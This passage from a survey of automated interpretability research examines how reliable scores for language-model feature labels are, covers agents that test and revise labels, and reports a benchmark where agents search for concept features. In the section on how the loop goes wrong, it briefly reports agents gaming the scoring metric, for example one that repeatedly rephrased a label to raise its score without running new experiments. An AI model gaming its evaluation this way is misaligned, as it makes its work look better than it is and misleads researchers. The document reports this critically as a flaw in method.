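$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, even a small $f$ dominates the denominator. The table gives the example's results for several measures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the correlation is between the judge's flags and the feature's real on–off state.

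| Measure | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Accuracy goes up slightly on ordinary text, where a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time. AUROC does not change, because it compares one active snippet with one inactive snippet however rare the active ones are. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing labels of features with different frequencies, but it does not measure how often a label will be wrong in use.

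One active snippet in a hundred is also too high a rate for a typical SAE feature. Paulo and colleagues put the usual share of activating contexts below 0.01 per cent. At that rate, fewer than one in 500 of the snippets the same judge flagged would be active.

Changing the formula for a balanced test does not help if the test has too few inactive examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive contexts and takes the harmonic mean of the judge's success on each, so a label that fits everything scores zero. The judge in the example would still average about 0.9 on its underlying success rates. It would make no false alarms 81 per cent of the time with four inactive contexts, and 60 per cent of the time with ten. These tests can still compare whole dictionaries, since false alarms add up over hundreds of features, but they give little information about one feature's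 precision.

It is better to measure $r$ and $f$ separately and combine them using the feature's real frequency. Researchers can oversample active excerpts to estimate $r$, as long as the calculation corrects for it. In the example, $f$ has to fall from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent for precision to reach 50 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a researcher needs about 330 random inactive excerpts with no false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that $f$ is that low. On a balanced test, the same improvement would raise accuracy only from 92.5 to 94.5 per cent.

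### Testing the tests for broad labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures detect when a concept is too narrow or too broad for a neuron. They started from the correct concept for each neuron. In one test they randomly removed half of the inputs the concept covers, which makes it too narrow. In the other they added random inputs until it covered twice as many, which makes it too broad. A usable measure should score the altered concept lower than the correct one in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

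Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the overlap between the concept and the activations, divided by everything either covers) and the area under the precision–recall curve. When the concept became too broad, AUROC fell noticeably for only 59 per cent of the real neurons and balanced accuracy for 54 per cent. Correlation fell for nearly all of them on uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60 per cent on a top-and-random sample. The same measure can therefore pass or fail depending on how the researcher samples the text.

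Most of the failures happen because the neurons are rarely active. For neurons active on more than a tenth of inputs, almost every measure could detect the broad label. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall in score of less than 0.001 as no change, so AUROC's penalty for giving a rare feature a broad label is too small to be useful.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues had already tested 300 of OpenAI's published neuron labels, all of which scored at least 0.8 on the top-and-random test. (They counted about 1,700 neurons with labels scoring that high, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000.) For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, and the team tested whether the neuron activated on it. When they checked the generated sentences by hand, over 95 per cent were valid. They also searched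 a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fit the label.

On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the text that fit its label, and the label covered 50 per cent of the text that activated the neuron. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this high-scoring group, OpenAI's score had a correlation of -0.1 with F1, so a label scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one scored 0.8.

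They illustrate the gap with a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the test can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that happening is about 0.5 per cent.

Some of the missing recall reflects a stricter test than OpenAI's. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI wrote the labels from the strongest excerpts and described a score above 0.8 as covering most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. This difference explains less of the shortfall in precision, because a person reading the label "days of the week" would expect Thursday to count.

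SAE features seem to do better, though the evidence is weaker. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to turn labels into regular expressions (exact text-matching patterns), then compared the patterns' matches with the features' activations. About half of the tested labels matched almost perfectly, with F1 of at least 99.5 per cent. The other half were too broad, to varying degrees. The researchers describe this check as informal, and it works only for labels that a text pattern can express, which are probably easier than average.

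They also describe an error that no sampling from the same text can reveal. If a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset never contains "Tom" anywhere else, the label "Tom" will get a perfect score. Someone has to write new text to find the missing condition, but text written from the label has its own bias. For its "input score", *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, then compares their average activations. If a feature responds to all cats and its label is "black cats", the model writes about black cats and the label passes. Oikarinen and colleagues find that generated tests generally favour narrow labels, so researchers need both generated text and a search of real activations, as Huang and colleagues used.

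A test can also leak the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the current version of Delphi always marks the same position in its incorrect fuzzing examples, and that some runs mark more tokens in the incorrect examples than in the correct ones. A scorer could use either pattern to answer correctly without reading the label. Chen then cut stretches of natural text at random points, which removes the position clue. On 49 features, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open 8-billion-parameter simulator got 0.194 and 0.019, so both scorers were using the labels on this text. Chen recommends reporting, next to every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the label. Shuffling the labels is an easy first version of that check. Neither check can catch the errors that an explainer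 and a judge may share if they are drawn from similar models, or cases where both mislead in the same way.

### The same feature on different text

Even an accurate label may hold only for the kind of text its authors looked at. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The team ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources, which were Quora questions, two collections from Wikipedia, and novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from a given source that activated it most strongly.

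In the Quora data, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in one of the Wikipedia collections described events on particular dates, and those in the novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists of sentences would have given a convincing label, and a test on more sentences from the same source could easily have confirmed it.

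Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the lists of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Lists for random directions contained a pattern 82 per cent of the time, although there is no reason to think BERT uses those directions. A clear theme among a neuron's top-activating sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

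Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of that space, and neighbouring sentences have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a theme, but the theme depends on the source. The annotation covered only 25 neurons, and the team studied one vector per sentence in one older model, so the 2.5 figure may not carry over to SAE features on individual tokens.

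One response is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, a dataset assembled from many smaller ones. The paper argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently, and that a pattern is more meaningful if it appears across several parts of the Pile. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if all of a neuron's strongest activations came from one kind of text.

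More recent work measures how much scores depend on the text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time: the dataset, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which has a judge rate natural text for the concept and checks whether high activations pick out the text that contains it. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation,

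$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

which compares the differences between features with the variation in a single feature's score across repeated tests. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
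| Draw of examples | -0.02 / -0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | -0.01 / -0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(Each cell gives Pythia, then Apertus.)

Simulation and detection scores are consistent when only the wording changes, so the judge is not answering at random. Most of the instability comes from which examples are drawn. With a new draw from the same dataset, a feature's simulation score had essentially no relation to its previous one. The ten best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the earlier ten about as much as two random lists of ten out of 250 would, which is fewer than one shared feature on average.

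Average scores hide this variation. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four datasets, so a researcher who reports only averages could conclude that the test is stable. But using the scores to choose ten features for further study produces a different list each time. The choice of SAE design accounted for less of the variation than the procedure did, so a small difference between scores in two papers may not reflect a difference between their SAEs.

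Some variation between datasets is legitimate, since a feature for Python code should score differently on Wikipedia. But results also diverged between the Pile and C4, both collections of general web text. The ICC falls when a test is noisy, but also when the features' true scores are similar, so the low figures for fuzzing don't necessarily mean it is noisy. This may partly explain why fuzzing agreed best with human raters in one study but was the least reliable score in another. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single judge, Gemini Flash, and one layer per model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

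They advise repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing SAEs or selecting features. If the ICC is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance, the scores are not reliable enough for that use. They also ask authors to report the dataset, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer.

### High scores for untrained networks

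A stable, precise score could still describe something that the subject model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized parameters. Some copies kept the trained representation of each token, some had every parameter replaced with random numbers, and some used the model's original state before training. As a control, the team gave the trained model new random noise in place of a token's representation each time the token appeared.

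In one study, researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

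The labels for the random networks may be accurate. A random network still gives each token a consistent representation, so an SAE can recover features that respond to a single token. "The word 'river'" may correctly describe such a feature, in which case its high score is justified. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found what the model learned.

To find a difference that the scores did not reflect, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The spread is only a rough measure of abstraction, since it was also high for the noise control, but it does show that the two sets of features differ. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of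 the subject model, so that a researcher can report how far the trained model exceeds it. They do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random network contains.

### From prediction to cause

All of these tests concern when a feature is active. Huang and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's labels identify neurons that the model uses. They used activation patching, which they illustrate with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from a prompt that names the year 2000 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

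They tested GPT-2 XL on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which cover 27 per cent of OpenAI's labels. One task was to name a country's capital. For each task they chose neurons in three ways: by the score of a matching label, at random, and by how closely the neuron's activations followed the relevant words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than those chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best followed the relevant words accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

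They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. This limits what the experiment can show about any one label, because a neuron can represent a concept while other neurons carry the same information. But it does not explain why the labels were a much worse guide to where to intervene than the activations were in the same experiment.

Intervention scoring, the fifth of Paulo and colleagues' scores, tests a label for a feature's effect. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally (text $g$) and once with the feature's activation changed (text $i$). A scoring model then measures how much more likely the label $z$ becomes after reading the changed text:

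$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big].$$

A strong enough intervention on a feature can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to label but uninformative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions for the next token. In Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than random ones, and their own labels scored higher than labels assigned at random. The "output score" in *SAEExplainer* works like Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, in which a judge uses the label to pick out the steered text. Both tests measure what a feature does under steering, which may differ from what it does at the activation levels it reaches in ordinary text.

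A good score from simulation, detection or fuzzing supports a prediction about when the feature will be active on text similar to the test text, though the expected number of false alarms depends on how rare the feature is. It does not support the claim that the model uses the feature for what the label describes. Taking the feature from an SAE does not by itself support that claim either. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods, tested how well different methods locate the variables a model uses in a task, and SAE features did no better than neurons. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by switching off a feature labelled with it should first measure whether doing so changes the behaviour.

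## Letting an agent test and revise a label

An explainer that writes a label in one pass cannot test it. If every excerpt it receives contains "can't", for example, it cannot determine whether the feature responds to that word alone or to negative contractions in general. An interpretability agent can write a sentence with "won't", run it through the subject model and measure the feature's activation.

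### The loop

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a typical version, in which GPT-5 does all the writing and judging:

1. The agent reads the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes several rival labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right.
3. It runs the text through the subject model and records the activation.
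4. It accepts the label, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has accepted or rejected every label or has run out of turns. It then combines the accepted labels into a final description, which can list several unrelated meanings.

How much the agent learns depends on the texts it writes in step 2. Suppose that labels $A$ and $B$ are rivals and $x$ is the measured result. By Bayes' rule,

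$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)} .$$

If both labels predict the same result, the last fraction is about 1 and the test barely changes the odds, however strongly the feature activates. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the one-pass label was English negative contractions using "n't". A sentence with "can't" fits both that label and the narrower label "can't", so it doesn't help choose between them. SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and settled on the narrower label. For a Gemma feature about locks in multithreaded code, SAGE tried "He turned the lock on the door". This did not activate the feature, so SAGE could rule out ordinary locks.

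### FIND and MAIA

Researchers at MIT developed this approach before anyone applied it to SAE features. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built FIND, a benchmark of functions they had written themselves, so they knew the right answers. An agent could only choose inputs and observe outputs. Some functions took numbers, some took text, and some imitated neurons that respond to one concept. Given an imitation neuron for ground transport, an agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice the response to "car", and then check planes and boats.

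The agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They usually identified the general behaviour but missed local exceptions, such as a range of inputs where the function was noisy or irregular, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Giving them relevant inputs at the start helped considerably.

Much of the same team then turned to real vision models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding the images that most activate a neuron, creating and editing images, and summarising the results. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, MAIA can generate images of a dog indoors and of an empty lawn to see which activates the neuron. Its descriptions predicted which new images would activate a neuron about as well as human experts' descriptions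 did. But MAIA sometimes confirmed its first idea when the evidence did not support it, or drew conclusions from very few experiments. It also depended on the image generator, since an image that doesn't show what MAIA asked for tests the wrong thing.

### One feature, round by round

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando publish the labels and scores from each round for several features. One is feature 9004 in the first layer of Gemma 2, the feature for informal French mentioned at the start. After testing the labels, InterpAgent ranks them on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and averages the ranks, so a lower average is better. One of the measures is Cohen's $d$,

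$$d=\frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{s},$$

where $\bar a^{+}$ is the feature's mean activation on texts that should activate it, $\bar a^{-}$ is its mean on the controls (similar texts that should not), and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation.

| Round | Label (shortened) | Detection F1 | Fuzzing | $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
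| 1 | Colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| 2 | Informal French, particularly about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| 3 | Informal French, focusing on technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 0.00 | -0.72 | 3.50 |
| 4 | Informal French, focusing on technology and pragmatic usage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

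Nearly all the improvement came from the first revision. Many people would have accepted the one-shot label because of its detection score of 0.89, but its $d$ of zero means that the texts that should have activated the feature did so no more than the controls. Round 1 fixed this by adding French to the label.

The later rounds mostly reword the same idea. The labels from rounds 1 and 3 mean almost the same thing, yet $d$ fell from 2.24 to -0.72, so the texts for the round 3 label activated the feature less than the controls did. A change that large probably comes from the texts, not the label. Round 2 ranked first only because of its fuzzing score, which was based on at most five examples, and without that score it ties with round 1.

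All four revisions also kept the one-shot label's reference to technology. The obvious test is to try informal French about cooking. If the feature activates on that too, technology doesn't belong in the label. The published trace omits the test texts, so a reader can't tell whether the agent tried anything like this.

### Measured gains

In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main result, one of the four refined labels ranked first, ahead of the one-shot label, for 83 per cent of 60 features when Claude 4 Sonnet ran the loop. The same happened for 79 per cent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini.

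These figures are less impressive than they look, because four refined labels compete with a single baseline. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would come first 80 per cent of the time. If the refined labels were near-copies of each other, as they are for the French feature, the expected figure would be closer to 50 per cent. The Claude and Gemini results may include a real gain, but the win rate doesn't measure its size. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than the label from any single refinement round. Comparing the one-shot label with the final one on fresh text would be more informative.

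Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B. They compared its labels with one-pass labels in Neuronpedia's style, using GPT-5 to write both sets. For "generative accuracy", a model writes sentences from the label, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half its highest recorded level. Averaged over all the layers and models, SAGE's labels scored 0.59 and the one-pass labels 0.30. "Predictive accuracy", the simulation correlation from the previous section, was 0.71 with SAGE, compared with 0.64 for the one-pass labels.

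The smaller gain, in predictive accuracy, is the better guide to label quality. SAGE accepts a label when text written from it activates the feature, and generative accuracy repeats that test with new sentences. A label that covers only part of what the feature responds to can do very well on both tests. Predictive accuracy uses existing text with high, medium and low activations, so a label can score lower for what it leaves out. For Qwen3-4B, predictive accuracy barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.68.

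*Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a 2026 workshop paper by Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, examines whether refinement can explain features that initially make no sense. On SAE features that are difficult to interpret, their agents' prediction accuracy was 7.7 per cent higher than that of current one-pass methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to activate on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. They conclude that many features thought to be uninterpretable may only be hard to explain in one pass.

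The example supports this conclusion better than the average does. One clear case is enough to show that some opaque features have a describable meaning, but an average improvement of 7.7 per cent doesn't show how many do. Any such comparison also has to allow for selection. If researchers choose features because their one-pass labels scored badly, some of those scores were low by chance, and a second attempt will tend to score higher even if the method is no better.

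Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found no gain from using an agent. They read 50 of Delphi's one-pass labels for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were wrong and three were unclear. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools meant to fix these problems, including tests with negative examples and steering. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6 per cent across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8 per cent for Delphi's, and each method scored higher on 13 features.

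Human experts with the same kinds of tools averaged only 67.6 per cent. For one feature, an expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the human scores as weak evidence that the SAE features limit how well any label can score. The scores can be explained at least as well by the judge model having trouble applying a label with several conditions, so that the score falls as the label becomes more precise. Some of the agent's labels were better in ways the averages don't reflect. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", and the agent correctly attributed it to nouns related to television.

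### Where refinement helped

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which features benefit. It tests an agent called DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. DAFI writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related, then revises any that fail their tests. The score for the first description combines two rates: how often texts that fit the description activate the feature, and how often closely related texts that don't fit it leave the feature inactive.

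For 161 of the 250 features, refinement did not change the lower of these two rates. It raised the share of related texts that the descriptions excluded from 94 to 96 per cent in the first layer, and from 74 to 94 per cent in layer 24. One-pass labels were therefore good enough for most early features, which often respond to particular words or word fragments, but tended to be too broad in later layers. Refinement helped more often with descriptions of what a feature promotes, improving their scores for 70 per cent of features.

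DAFI used an average of 2.9 rounds per feature, and only eight features reached the limit of ten. Another feature took five rounds. Its first label mixed "added" with words about supplements. The final label covered words for adding, such as "addition" and "append", in several languages, and excluded "extra" and "supplementary".

Another feature depends on a combination of words, which experiments can reveal but excerpts may not. The agent placed each of Gemma's 255,994 ordinary tokens after the start-of-text marker, and none activated the feature. It then put "Despite" before each token, and 39 of the tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance".

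On 100 of the features, DAFI's input descriptions scored 91 per cent and SAGE's scored 78 per cent. DAFI has an advantage because it selects its final descriptions using the same kind of score that the comparison reports. It also recalculates the activation threshold for each description, so two descriptions of the same feature may be tested against different thresholds.

| System | Subject model and features | Baseline | Change | Cost per feature |
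|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpAgent (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | Gemma 2, 60 to 1,600 features | One-shot label by the same model | A refined label ranks first for 64 to 83% | $0.006, up from $0.0002, with GPT-4o mini |
| SAGE (Han and colleagues) | Three models, 120 features | One-pass label by GPT-5 | Predictive accuracy 0.64 to 0.71 | About 0.8 million tokens, as measured by Liu and colleagues |
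| DAFI (Liu and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B, 250 features | Its own first draft | Input score 83 to 93% | About 0.76 million tokens for all three descriptions |
| Haiku agent (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | Gemma-2-2B, 27 features | Delphi | Average score 83.8 to 81.6% | $0.39 to $1.70 |

For comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to label and score 540 features in one pass with GPT-4.1, or roughly 9 cents each. Only $5 of that was for writing the labels. The cost multiples for agents are large partly because an untested one-pass label costs so little.

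### How the loop goes wrong

An agent that mainly writes texts that fit its label will rarely discover that the label is too narrow, as in the "black cats" example from the previous section. Testing unrelated text won't help, because the feature is inactive there whichever label is right. The agent needs to test texts that fall just outside the label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) uses a similar approach for labels that are too broad. Its method searches for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and the paper finds that these sentences expose biases in existing methods.

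Agents also stop too early. SAGE's instructions treat two or three tests as enough for each label. A label that is right about only half the texts it covers will pass three independent tests one time in eight. If the agent starts with four labels of that quality, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac18\right)^4\approx 0.41 .$$

More rounds do not necessarily help, because an agent that keeps the label with the best of several noisy scores will tend to overestimate that label's accuracy. Suppose five labels are each correct on 80 per cent of possible texts, and the agent tests each on a different set of 24. The standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/24}\approx0.08$. The highest of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the winning label will appear to be right nearly 90 per cent of the time, only because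 its texts happened to be easier. Scoring the final label once, on texts the agent did not use during revision, avoids this bias.

Agents can also learn to exploit the score. An early version of DAFI's output score rewarded a description for covering the ten tokens a feature promoted most. Vague descriptions covered all ten, so the team added a penalty for also covering tokens the feature suppresses. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories about one feature over five rounds, then spent 45 attempts rephrasing its label to gain 2 per cent, without running another experiment. It rarely used steering, because what it learned about a feature's output did not improve the score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

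The agent also loses information over long runs. Several times it found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. Its runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and early findings were often missing from the final label. A tool for saving observations and rereading them before the final answer consistently helped. Keeping every label with its evidence would also let the agent return to an earlier one.

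### When to pay for more rounds

One pass is usually enough for browsing a dictionary or for features that respond to a single word. If someone plans to steer a feature, or to cite it as evidence about a model's behaviour, a wrong label could do enough harm to justify even the most expensive of these loops. For other features, a sensible approach is to label everything in one pass, test each label on a dozen or so near misses, and send only the failures to an agent. DAFI's results suggest the failures will be more common in later layers.

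A feature's complexity alone is a less reliable reason to iterate. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports gains on difficult features, but Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did slightly worse than Delphi (74 per cent against 76) on the features whose activations were spread over the most tokens. That group had only five features, and the agent used a small model, so the result doesn't rule out gains with a stronger one.

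Another way to save money is to do the testing in advance. *SAEExplainer* uses activations as feedback to train an explainer, which then writes labels without running a loop for each feature. In one example, a feature had been labelled as third-person singular verbs, but text written from that label did not activate it. The trained explainer identified the word "Hates" in film titles. Users still have to test the resulting labels, because training reduces the number of errors but doesn't show which labels are still wrong.

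## Finding the features behind a concept or a behaviour

Labelling a feature means finding the concept it represents. Someone who wants to steer a model or explain an odd answer has to work in the other direction, from a concept or behaviour to the internal parts responsible for it. They can search the published labels, but many features share a label and some labels are wrong, so they still have to test each candidate.

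### A benchmark for feature search

SAEScientist-Bench, by Tan and colleagues, gives this search to an agent. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, real-estate listings, clinical symptom reports and cats. Three concepts appear twice because the agent looks for them in two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each layer has its own dictionary of 131,072 features, and the agent has to submit one of them.

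1. The agent receives a description of the concept and the names of the model and dictionary.
2. It writes texts that express the concept, up to 64 at a time, and a tool returns the features that activate most strongly on them.
3. It writes contrasting texts, such as the same passage in another language, and measures its candidates on those.
4. It repeats these steps as often as it likes within an hour, then submits a feature.

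Each task is scored on eight texts that express the concept, eight that are easy to confuse with it and four unrelated ones. The agent never sees these texts and has no internet access. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations. Tan and colleagues compare each submission with an expert reference, a feature that people chose in advance using Neuronpedia.

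The first score, Rank, measures how prominent the feature is:

$$\text{Rank}=100\times\frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f+r_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Here $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average position when the whole dictionary is sorted by activation on the eight concept texts, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert feature's. Matching the expert gives 100. The second score, selectivity, rescales the AUROC between the concept texts and the other twelve, so that guessing gives 0:

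$$\text{Selectivity}=100\times\max(0,\;2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1) .$$

For the third score, Gemma answers 20 instructions, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept:

$$\text{Steering}=25\times\max(0,\;S-C) .$$

$S$ is the average rating with steering along the submitted feature. $C$ is the average rating without steering or with steering along a random direction, whichever is higher. The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows six of the ten agents, with scores averaged over three runs of every task.

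| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The best agents come close to the expert reference at separating a concept from its controls, but their features steer only about half as well. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's design. The tool returns only activations and ranks, so an agent can't test how well a feature steers before submitting it.

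Steering with candidate features before choosing one would probably help a lot. Agents chose the same feature in all three runs on only 20 to 55 per cent of tasks, and some of their choices steered much better than others. Grok's average steering score is 31.5, but taking its best run on each task raises it to 46.0, which closes more than half the gap to the expert. A user could get much of this benefit by running the search several times and steering with each feature it returns.

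The order of the top three agents means little, since less than a point separates them and Kimi's scores vary by about two points between runs. The rank correlation of 0.8 with general model ability, mentioned at the start, is also weak evidence because it covers only four models, and a random ordering of four would match at least that well one time in six.

### Good tests, misread results

In one run of the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same short passage about a trip to a bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which is a good test because only the language changes. One feature activated at 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The stronger activation on English ruled this feature out, but the model submitted it anyway. On the scoring texts, the feature stayed inactive on two of the eight Portuguese sentences, and steering with it never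 produced Portuguese. The submission scored 13.9 overall.

Kimi K3 ran nearly the same test with a passage about a market. Its candidate feature activated at 26.33 on the Portuguese version, 1.80 on the Spanish and not at all on the English. The candidate was the expert feature, and it scored 95.0.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for clinical symptom reports. It wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a married accountant who doesn't smoke, and its candidate feature activated at 70.25 on that text. GLM dismissed this activation as negligible in its report. The feature seems to respond to the format of clinical notes. When Tan and colleagues steered Gemma with it and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma answered as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

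In the cat task, Opus 5 used its controls well. It compared two candidates:

| Text | Feature 19127 | Feature 62610 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat sleeping on a windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

Feature 19127 had the strongest activation in the dictionary on the windowsill text, so an agent that relied only on that measurement would have submitted it. Opus 5 concluded that 19127 was detecting the letters "cat" and correctly chose the expert feature, 62610.

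Opus 5 was right to reject feature 19127, but its explanation was probably wrong. Kimi K3 found the same feature in the Portuguese task, which uses the same layer, and measured 35.33 on its English market passage and 39.75 on the Spanish one. Neither passage contains "cat". The feature seems to respond to a wide range of text, which Opus 5 could have discovered with a control unrelated to cats or the word "cat". The mistake did no harm here, but it would if someone published "the substring 'cat'" as the feature's label.

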